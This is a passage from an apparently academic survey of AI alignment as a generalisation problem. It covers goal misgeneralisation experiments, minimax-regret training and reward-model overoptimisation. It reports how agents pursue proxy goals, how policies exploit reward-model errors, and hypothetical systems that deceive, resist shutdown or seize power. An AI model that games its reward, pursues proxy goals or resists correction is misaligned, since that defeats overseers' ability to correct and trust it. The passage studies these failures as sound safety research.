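How long a description must be depends on what information the learner already has. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, someone without *Hamlet* would need the full text, while someone who has memorised it needs only the title. They therefore measure simplicity relative to all the information available to the learner. A network that has read a large part of human writing may need only a short pointer to "harmless", whereas the coffee robot would need the concept spelled out. This is the most promising reply to the claim that nothing favours what people want. Developers influence the bias indirectly by choosing what the network reads first,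 and people who cared about harm and honesty wrote much of that text.

The reply has limits even for an ideal learner. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that their ideal predictor's total loss exceeds any rival's by at most a constant plus the information about the data that the rival contains and the ideal predictor lacks. So nobody could write a much better predictor without already knowing something about the data. The theorem does not guarantee that the ideal predictor is right. It covers only one measure of loss, and no computer can run the method in full.

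Comparing a learning algorithm with an ideal predictor can help diagnose its mistakes. For example, image classifiers sometimes distinguish water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If an ideal predictor would avoid this mistake given the same photographs, the learning algorithm is at fault. If it would make the same mistake, the photographs support the wrong answer and someone has to supply more information. The same comparison applies to an assistant that has learned to please annotators. If their approval and the user's interest never differed in training, a better algorithm may not help.

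### Whether the world corrects values as it corrects beliefs

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that observation corrects false beliefs but not unwanted values. If a system believes a bridge can carry ten tonnes when it can carry only five, it will discover the error when the bridge collapses. But if the system places no value on the people underneath, it may predict the collapse perfectly, and nothing it observes afterwards will count as an error.

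In supervised learning terms, each new observation provides a label for the system's last factual prediction, even in new situations. Labels for values come from people, and only for the cases they look at. A system could therefore keep becoming more capable in new situations long after people had stopped correcting its values.

The contrast is real but less sharp than the bridge example suggests. Many false beliefs go untested for years. People also correct unwanted values when they complain about a product or retrain it, though they have to notice the problem while they can still act. What people want is also a matter of fact. A system that misjudges a tenant's wishes will often find out from her reaction, so its beliefs about human values will improve along with its other beliefs. This would help a system that is motivated to do what people want, much as the participant in the Turner exchange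 suggested, but not one that understands people's wishes and is indifferent to them.

Beren Millidge has made the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. One reason to believe this is that judging a result is often easier than achieving it. Most people can tell that a flat is warm, but few can repair a boiler. Another reason comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote his essay on the subject. He points out that language models first train on a vast amount of human writing, so they have to grasp concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty before later training shapes their motives. This makes it more likely that the motives will use those concepts. He contrasts this with evolution, which could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness because early humans had no such concept. He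 also grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

Carlsmith thinks existing models support some optimism, because their good behaviour has carried over fairly well to inputs at least somewhat unlike their training data. He complains that many pessimists treat failures, such as the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot under the name Sydney, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the rarity of such failures as evidence that it is easy. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why technical alignment is hard, partly agrees, and accepts the observation that "Claude seems basically nice, by and large" as some evidence about current language models such as Anthropic's Claude. But the essay predicts that future systems will differ in relevant ways, and it regards learning from human text as safer than reinforcement learning.

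Soares and Millidge could both be right about the point each emphasises. Values may be easier to learn than skills, and may also be corrected less once a system has learned them wrongly. Networks' good record is evidence against the idea that they acquire values at random. It is weaker evidence against a rule that departs from the intended values only where people can't check, because people compiled the record from cases they could check.

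### Values that nobody has defined yet

Stuart Armstrong doubts that every new situation has a right answer. The argument so far has assumed that one exists and that the examples fail to identify it. A goal such as "prevent human suffering" refers to objects in somebody's model of the world, such as humans and suffering, and may no longer have a clear meaning when that model changes. For example, it is unclear whether an imperfect digital copy of a person would count as human, or whether a mind made by merging several people would count as one sufferer or many. People have intuitions about how to extend the goal to such cases, but no definition that settles them. If Armstrong is right, someone would have to decide how to label these cases before adding them to the training set.

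Armstrong concludes that most well-known alignment failures are failures to extend values to new situations, and that dividing alignment into smaller parts cannot avoid the problem. One of his examples is a system designed to be indifferent to whether people switch it off. It will not resist being switched off, but it has no reason to preserve the switch and might melt it down to make a commemorative coin. To be useful, the system would have to understand what the switch is for and respect that purpose in situations its designers never considered. He would therefore try to build systems that extend values at least as well as people do.

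By Armstrong's standard, a learner would succeed if it extended values as a thoughtful person would, even in cases where thoughtful people disagree. But his conclusion is partly a matter of classification. Almost any failure can be described as an assumption breaking down in a new setting, and that description does not show how to prevent it. Plaut, who also sees much of AI safety as a problem of generalisation, leaves out faults already present in training and harm caused by interactions between systems that each behave safely alone.

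### How human-like safe motives have to be

Carlsmith sets a lower requirement for the inductive bias than Armstrong does. His essay responds to a claim he attributes to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, that current methods will produce systems with strange, inhuman motives and that such systems will destroy what people care about once they are powerful enough. He thinks the first part is quite plausible. He also accepts that a system optimising extremely hard for even slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a world roughly worthless to humans.

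But Carlsmith argues that developers can instead aim for a system that follows instructions safely, meaning it turns down opportunities to "go rogue" by deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seizing power. A motive to reject such actions is more like a person's refusal to steal than a plan for the future of the world. The motive has to produce a refusal in the dangerous situations the system actually meets, but it need not use human concepts or match human judgement in every case. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough for many uses, including some outside their training data.

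This greatly reduces what training has to determine. The coffee robot would no longer need the right value for every object in the kitchen, as long as it stopped and asked before breaking anything. But by the counting theorem, half of all rules that correctly refuse every rogue option seen in training would accept any given new rogue option, so safety still depends on a bias towards refusing. Carlsmith acknowledges that inhuman motives make it harder to predict whether a system will refuse. He also worries that a system with some long-term goals could look for the nearest harmful strategy that it has no scruples against. He is more hopeful than Soares and Yudkowsky, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on systems with strange motives that are smarter than humans, and wants any period of relying on them to be short.

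The acceptable error rate also depends on how often the opportunities arise. A system that refuses each rogue option with 99.9% reliability has only a 37% chance of refusing a thousand in a row, if the refusals are independent. Refusals by copies of one network would not be independent, because the copies share weights, so a type of situation that leads one copy to accept would probably lead the others to accept as well.

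## Goals that match the intended one only in training

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin ended the level and earned 10 points, the only reward in the game. The agents became good at this. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

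In every training level, heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earned the same reward, so the reward could not separate the two goals. The coffee robot was a thought experiment about this kind of ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues present their results as the first demonstrations of this ambiguity in trained agents.

### A wrong goal, a lost skill or a wrong reward

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a policy earns little reward outside its training distribution because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′, from the reward R it was trained on. R′ is a proxy goal. Optimising it led to nearly the same behaviour as optimising R in training, but leads to different behaviour outside the training distribution. Ji and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward hacking.

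A policy can also earn little reward because it has lost its skill, which in CoinRun would mean that the character dies or gets stuck. In reward hacking, a policy earns a high score on a faulty reward. The CoinRun agents instead scored badly on the reward they had trained on, which correctly described what the researchers wanted.

To tell a wrong goal from a lost skill, one has to decide whether behaviour is purposeful. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two explanations of a path τ through an environment:

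p_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d).

The first sum runs over possible goals R, and P(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take path τ. The second sum runs over devices d, which are fixed rules for moving without a goal. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and p_agent is larger on average than p_device.

A test of the definition used scripted walks across a 20-by-20 grid. A walker that went straight to the goal's former location was classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, compared with about 0.07 for a walker that knew only one route and otherwise wandered at random. Both were designed to be clear cases. In a large environment, the sums quickly become impossible to compute, and the prior probability of each goal is hard to specify. In practice, researchers guess a proxy goal and check whether the behaviour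 fits it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the definition to systems trained without reinforcement learning. They also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough to make it do the task. Neither definition requires the network to represent the goal internally.

One example from Shah and colleagues shows both a wrong goal and a lost skill in the same agent. Other researchers had trained it to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, with reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. For part of the time, a partner bot that knew the order moved around the same space, and the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill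 and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing reward, even though its inputs included past rewards. It did far worse than a policy that moved at random, which shows that skilled pursuit of a wrong goal can do more harm than incompetence.

When the reward comes from human judgements, it can be hard to tell whether the reward was correct. InstructGPT, an early language model tuned on human preferences, answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed tips. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training included few harmful requests. If so, "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". But annotators had instructions to put helpfulness first, and some may have preferred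 the tips, in which case the reward itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were quite noisy, and Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

### Why agents pick up proxy goals

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization has two preconditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new setting, and some proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Almost every realistic task meets both conditions, so which goal the agent learns depends mainly on its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because the proxies either use simpler features or give more frequent signs of progress.

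In one maze experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then tested it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. As the No Free Lunch count implies, the training examples alone gave no reason to prefer colour to shape. The preference came from the network and the learning algorithm. It is a mistake only if the developer meant "find the line" and not "find the yellow thing", and the agent could not have learned which was meant from the training mazes.

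In a game called Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was most of the task. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless and the detours delayed the reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held. The agent probably learned to pursue keys because collecting them was a frequent sign of progress in training.

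Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite earlier work showing that learners with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. A proxy goal can therefore be an efficient way to do well in training, and training may do little to remove it.

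### How much variety removes a proxy

In CoinRun, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in tests when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, and a higher percentage helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. The training examples only had to make running to the end an unreliable way to get the coin.

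The two teams differ slightly on how completely the original agents ignored the coin. An agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so both teams measured how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agents reached visible coins more often than invisible ones. In the replication, the agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin.

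Other tasks needed more varied training. In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it ran to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained mice with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was by then often not in the corner.

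Training can also lack variety because its episodes are too short. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but each one destroys a monster on contact. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was sensible. In games of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and the agents from the short games then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They still collected more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so their goal lay somewhere between the intended one and the proxy of collecting shields. Agents trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like agents trained on games of 200.

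Training rewarded the short-game agents for apples and never for shields, which was enough information to identify the right goal, but this difference affected their scores too little to change what they learned. Shah and colleagues designed this game, like many of their examples, to produce the failure, and they acknowledge that such examples reveal little about how often it happens. The agent that followed its partner is better evidence on this point, because the people who trained it were studying something else.

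### A critic and a policy with different goals

The CoinRun agents had a critic as well as a policy, so Langosco and colleagues could examine a value function in the strict sense. They compared the critic's estimates of future reward for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, although it was the only source of reward.

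The critic's reliance on closeness to the end wall did no harm in training, because the coin was always beside that wall and closeness to either predicted reward equally well. But if the coin is far behind an agent that never turns back, the agent will earn no more reward, so the correct value estimate at the end wall is zero, yet the critic still gave a high one.

The researchers also measured how strongly each pixel affected the critic's estimate, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did. They treat this as weaker evidence than the comparison of images, because the coin may still have had some influence.

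The critic learned to value the end wall and the policy learned to move right, even though the learning algorithm uses the critic's estimates to adjust the policy. The researchers had rewarded neither. To test whether the policy sought out the wall, they built levels in which the character could pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, so an agent pursuing what the critic valued would have stopped there or come back.

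The critic and the policy shared their image-processing layers and learned from the same games. They could still diverge because no training level let the character past the wall, so "go to the wall" and "go right" led to the same moves. Nothing corrected the mismatch later because the policy chooses its moves without using the critic.

A developer therefore cannot determine a policy's goal by inspecting the value function used to train it. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could acquire a wrong goal even if its value function had learned the true values. A policy's goal could also differ from the one represented by a reward model, although the experiment did not include a reward model. The experiment also covered only one game and one learning algorithm, so it is not known how common such mismatches are.

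### Why good average performance is not enough

A random coin in 2% of levels greatly improved matters in CoinRun, but a small share of informative levels is not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse when it can fail. They use "level" for a complete description of one environment, such as a maze with the positions of the mouse and the cheese. Let V(π, θ) be the expected reward of policy π in level θ under the true goal. The regret of π is its shortfall from the best that any policy could do there:

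G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′.

Suppose the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. This is the case if the cheese is in the corner, or if walls cut it off completely, because then all policies get zero reward under the true goal and are therefore optimal for it. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has a regret of more than C under the true goal.

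In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The most worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximise average reward over the training distribution. It rarely finds the exact maximum, so let ε be the shortfall the developer accepts. The first theorem assumes rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average reward in training, is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and falls short of the best true reward in deployment by more than β · C.

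The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal in every level. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, and more than C but at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so the policy's average training loss is at most α. In deployment they make up a share β, and the policy loses more than C in each of them.

For example, let α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8. Then

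training shortfall ≤ α · 1 = 0.01, which is within ε = 0.02, and

deployment shortfall > β · C = 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72.

A policy that misses at most 1% of the possible reward in training could therefore miss almost three quarters of it in deployment. This loss is within the earlier bound of M times the training error. The distinguishing levels become 90 times as frequent, so the bound is 90 × 0.01 = 0.9.

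A larger α would rule out some bad policies. A policy that loses more than 0.8 in every distinguishing level has a training shortfall of more than 0.8 · α. Once α reached 2.5%, this shortfall would exceed 0.02 and the developer would reject the policy, but policies that fail in only some of the distinguishing levels could still pass. The theorem also shows only that training might find a bad policy. It does not model the inductive bias that determines which policy training does find.

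### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the largest regret instead of maximising the average reward. In this method, called minimax regret, an adversary chooses the mixture of levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains to minimise that regret. Their second theorem states that, for every α and β, any policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment.

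The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. It can then act optimally in each one, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If a policy's worst-case regret is at most ε, so is its regret on the deployment distribution, because that distribution is one of the mixtures the adversary could choose. With ε = 0.02, the deployment shortfall is at most 0.02. The policy from the first theorem would not meet the worst-case bound, because the adversary would give it only distinguishing levels, where its regret is above 0.8.

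However, 0.02 is a much stricter limit here than in ordinary training, because it applies to the loss in the worst level, while the earlier 0.02 applied to an average. The theorem replaces uncertainty about generalisation with a difficult optimisation problem, and its benefit depends on how close developers can come to solving that problem.

Having the adversary select levels for low reward works poorly, because the lowest rewards occur in levels that nobody can solve, and the policy learns nothing from them. When the researchers tried this, mazes with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of the adversary's selection for most training mixtures, and the policies did badly even in ordinary levels. Selecting for high regret doesn't favor unsolvable levels, because their regret is zero.

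### Results in small grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two approximations of minimax regret. In one, the adversary stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them. In the other, it also edits the stored levels to produce similar ones. They used three grid worlds. In two of them, a mouse looked for cheese, and the proxy was a corner in one and a dish in the other. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied α between 0.001% and 10% and tested the resulting policies on distinguishing levels.

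With ordinary training, the policies pursued the wrong goal until α was around 10% in the corner and keys worlds, and around 1% in the dish world, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold. The policies still did well in non-distinguishing levels, and in the others they competently pursued the corner, the dish or the keys. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods led to the intended behaviour at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. They generally succeeded by finding the rare distinguishing levels and using them far more often than random sampling would have.

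In the dish world, at the lowest shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

The choice of inputs also influenced which goal the mouse learned. The researchers had given the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to make the proxy easier to learn. With one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly reliable at low shares. The thresholds therefore depend on details of the set-up unrelated to how the developer defined the goal.

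To calculate regret, the adversary needs the highest reward that any policy could earn in a level. One estimate is the highest reward seen there so far. In the keys world this estimate made the regret calculations misleading, probably because high scores were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests. The version that edits levels then did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers supplied the exact maximum, computed by searching through possible routes, the same version was reliable in all three worlds at every α they tried above zero. For most real tasks, such as giving legal advice, nobody can compute that maximum.

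When α was zero, replaying levels did not help because there were no distinguishing levels. An adversary that edits levels could still succeed if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. Some mice also performed badly when the cheese was in particular positions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable system should also be better at finding situations in which a policy fails.

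### What the guarantee requires

Developers do not have to know the proxy goal in advance to use minimax regret. But as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, they must be able to train the system in situations where the proxy and intended goals call for different behavior. This is easy in a maze, but developers cannot put an assistant in charge of a city's housing authority as a test. If the two goals call for the same behavior in every situation developers can reach before deployment, they need another approach, such as training the system to ask for help when something is unfamiliar.

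The adversary also searches only the space of levels that developers define. In CoinRun, an adversary that could only move the coin would never produce a wall that the character can walk through. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about conditions that stay fixed throughout training. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants during it, although the user would prefer video calls. Developers in 2019 could have included a pandemic in training only if they had thought of one.

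The proof of the second theorem fails if the policy cannot observe everything that matters. Suppose two tenants send identical requests but need opposite advice, and good advice earns 1 while bad advice earns 0. The policy that minimizes worst-case regret gives each answer half the time, which has a regret of 0.5 for both tenants. If only the first tenant uses the system after launch, a policy that always gave her the right answer would have had no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the guarantee for such cases, equal to the difference between these two regrets. The difference here is 0.5, so with ε = 0.02 the permitted shortfall rises from 0.02 to 0.52. They suggest that a refinement of minimax regret could reduce this problem.

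They also assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. Suppose instead that the training reward puts the expected reward of every policy, in every level, within δ of its true value. A policy with a regret of at most ε under the training reward then has a true regret of at most

ε + 2δ,

because the training reward may overrate the policy by δ and underrate the best alternative by δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.12. With δ = 0.4 it is 0.82, which would allow a failure as large as the one in the example.

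In CoinRun the game itself registers the coin, so δ is zero. A reward model is likely to be least accurate in unusual situations, because annotators judged few of them, and those are the situations the adversary searches for. If the reward model scores a bad answer too highly, a policy that does not give that answer will appear to have high regret. The adversary will then select that situation for further training, and the policy will learn to give the bad answer.

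## Shift caused by the system's own optimisation and actions

An adversary that searches for high-regret situations will also find the reward model's mistakes, but ordinary training against that model can find them too. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, and some answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. The distribution of answers therefore shifts even if users keep sending the same prompts. Once a system is in use, its actions can cause further shifts by changing which situations it meets next.

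### How a policy leaves the reward model's data behind

In RLHF, annotators compare answers from an initial policy, so the reward model's training distribution consists of that policy's answers. The new policy usually starts as a copy of the initial one, but each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. After many updates, most answers may be of a kind the initial policy rarely generated, but the reward model still scores them based on the old comparisons.

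Best-of-n sampling is the simplest version of this shift. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the initial policy's answers to tenants cites a law that doesn't exist, and that the reward model gives these answers its highest scores because they look well researched. A mistake in 0.1% of answers would barely affect the results of a held-out test. With n = 1,000, however, the probability that at least one answer cites an invented law is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the developer keeps such an answer whenever there is one.

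Best-of-n can make any kind of answer at most n times as frequent, because the expected number of such answers among n candidates is n times their original frequency. So n replaces the factor M in the earlier bound for fixed distributions. In the example, the bound is 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%, which is uninformative. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

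### The rise and fall of the true score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before the reward model becomes misleading. Human comparisons were too expensive for this many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers held out 10% of these and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

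The gold model scores every answer by the same standard, so P(y|x) does not change. Any harm must come from the proxies failing to match its scores on the answers the policy now gives.

The researchers measured how far a policy π had moved from the initial policy π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))],

where the average is over answers y that the new policy writes. It is zero if the two policies are identical. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the average gold score, set to zero for the initial policy. The curves that fitted best were

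R(d) = d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. In the first curve, a is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and b determines how fast that gain fades. At the peak the slope is zero:

a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/(2b) and R = a²/(4b).

At d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak, the score returns to its initial value, and beyond that the optimised policy is worse than the initial one. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d = 2. This distance corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 candidates per prompt. The gain would disappear at d = 4, but reaching that distance would require about 24 million candidates. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger distances, and its curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

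The proxy score generally kept rising while the gold score fell, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. They give the example of a proxy that learns that longer answers are better, because this was true throughout its training data, and keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits their finding that b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking the answer with the highest proxy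 score would partly select for high noise values, so the gold score would still rise, but more slowly than the proxy score.

Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise the proxy more. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The experiments covered only these two policy sizes.

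Training directly on comparisons, without a reward model, leads to a similar decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred as a stand-in for the gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted it well. The best-of-n curve fitted about equally well, so the results do not show which formula is right. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

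The gold model can't reveal errors in the annotators' own judgements, because it is correct by definition in this set-up. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model. They considered the models of 2022 too weak to do this.

### What a penalty on divergence ensures

The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The policy then trains to maximise the average of

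r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where r(y) is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the second term is β times the KL divergence. The policy that maximises this objective exactly is

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by e^(1/β). With β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000.

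The formula shows that the penalty gives no probability to answers the initial policy could never have written. For a language model this is a weak assurance, since it gives almost any text some tiny probability. The penalty also keeps the average divergence low, but a low average is compatible with a huge increase in one rare kind of answer. Suppose a harmful kind of answer made up one in a million of the initial policy's answers and now makes up 10%, while the rest keep their relative frequencies. The divergence is

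0.1 · log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.06.

Best-of-7 sampling has about the same divergence, 1.09, but can make any kind of answer at most seven times as frequent, whereas the increase here is 100,000-fold. Gao and colleagues likewise advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. A policy change can raise the divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can transform behaviour while adding little divergence.

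In their reinforcement-learning runs, the gold score depended only on the divergence the policy had reached, not on the strength of the penalty. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It allowed a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far a policy exploits the reward model's mistakes without correcting them, and developers still need an independent measure of quality to decide where to stop.

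### A bound on the error from reward shift

A developer who evaluates a trained policy with a reward model wants to know how far the result may be from the truth. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound on this gap for rewards between 0 and 1. The measured objective is the average score minus the divergence penalty, over n prompts with K answers each. The true objective uses the reward people would really assign and the exact penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most the sum of three terms:

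sampling: (1 + 2βτ) · [√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nK))],

reward shift: C · √L, and

clipping: β · E[|ℓ − ℓ_τ|].

The sampling term comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality once to the prompts and once to the answers. ℓ is the logarithm log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the penalty. A few answers can have extreme values of ℓ that destabilise training, so developers often clip ℓ to the range [−τ, τ], which gives ℓ_τ. A higher τ allows more variation between answers, which makes the sampling term larger. With n = 10,000, K = 4, β = 0.1, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.044. Generating more answers to the same prompts shrinks only the second square root, so it cannot make up for having too few prompts.

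In the reward-shift term, L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of its own training data. C measures how much the answers and prompts have changed since then. If w is the ratio of a case's probability under the new policy to its probability in the reward model's training data, then

C = √E[w²],

with the average taken over the training data. C is 1 if nothing has changed. The proof writes the reward model's average error e under the new policy as E[w·e] over the training data, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most √E[w²] · √E[e²].

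For the charity whose clients' requests rose from 1% to 40% of the total, E[w²] is about 16.4 and C is about 4. If the reward model's mean squared error is 0.01, it is typically off by about 0.1 on its own data, but the term is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Best-of-n sampling from the policy that supplied the training answers gives C = n/√(2n − 1), provided the prompts are the same and no two answers tie. At n = 200, C is about 10, so with the same error the term reaches 1 and the bound gives no information, because rewards only range from 0 to 1.

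The clipping term is the average amount the threshold cuts off, multiplied by β. If β = 0.1, 1% of answers have ℓ = 15, and the rest stay within the threshold of 5, the term is 0.1 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.01. Evaluating on more prompts does not reduce it, because it is a difference between two objectives, not a sampling error.

The bound assumes that the new policy stays within the support of the reward model's training data. If the policy produces answers that had zero probability there, C is infinite. Developers also cannot normally observe L, because annotators say which of two answers is better, not how good each one is. The bound is therefore mainly useful for showing what to improve. Tang and colleagues split C into one factor for changed prompts and another for changed answers, which call for different remedies. Collecting comparisons on answers closer to those the new policy produces would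 reduce the second factor. Even when C is large, the reward model may happen to be accurate on the new answers.

### Reward models on other people's comparisons

Researchers don't need to optimise a policy to measure how well a reward model copes with unfamiliar answers. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this in a weak-to-strong setting, where a small model labels the training data for a larger one. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

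The researchers used three public datasets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each, they trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of the training data with the original labels. The teacher then relabelled the other half, and a larger model, the student, learned from those labels. The teacher had about 1 billion parameters in the Llama family and 1.7 billion in the Qwen family, and the student had about 8 billion in both. The researchers tested the models on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and, without further training, on the two other datasets about the same quality. They averaged the results over three runs.

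The table shows some of the results, measured as the student's accuracy minus its teacher's, in percentage points. "Plain" students learned only from the teacher's labels, while "anchored" students also used the remedy Le and colleagues propose.

| Student | Trained on | Tested on | Plain: own dataset | Plain: other dataset | Anchored: own dataset | Anchored: other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
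| Llama | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 1.74 | 0.60 | 2.32 | 4.41 |
| Llama | Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 3.09 | 0.00 | 3.39 | 0.31 |
| Llama | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL | 4.91 | 2.26 | 5.49 | 4.62 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 1.48 | 0.52 | 1.48 | 1.65 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | −3.06 | −0.04 | 0.33 | −2.61 |

A student's lead over its teacher on its own dataset was a poor predictor of its lead on other datasets. A student that clearly beat its teacher on familiar comparisons sometimes had no lead on unfamiliar ones. But the full results are more positive than the paper's title suggests. Plain students beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 pairings of one dataset with another, often by more than on their own dataset.

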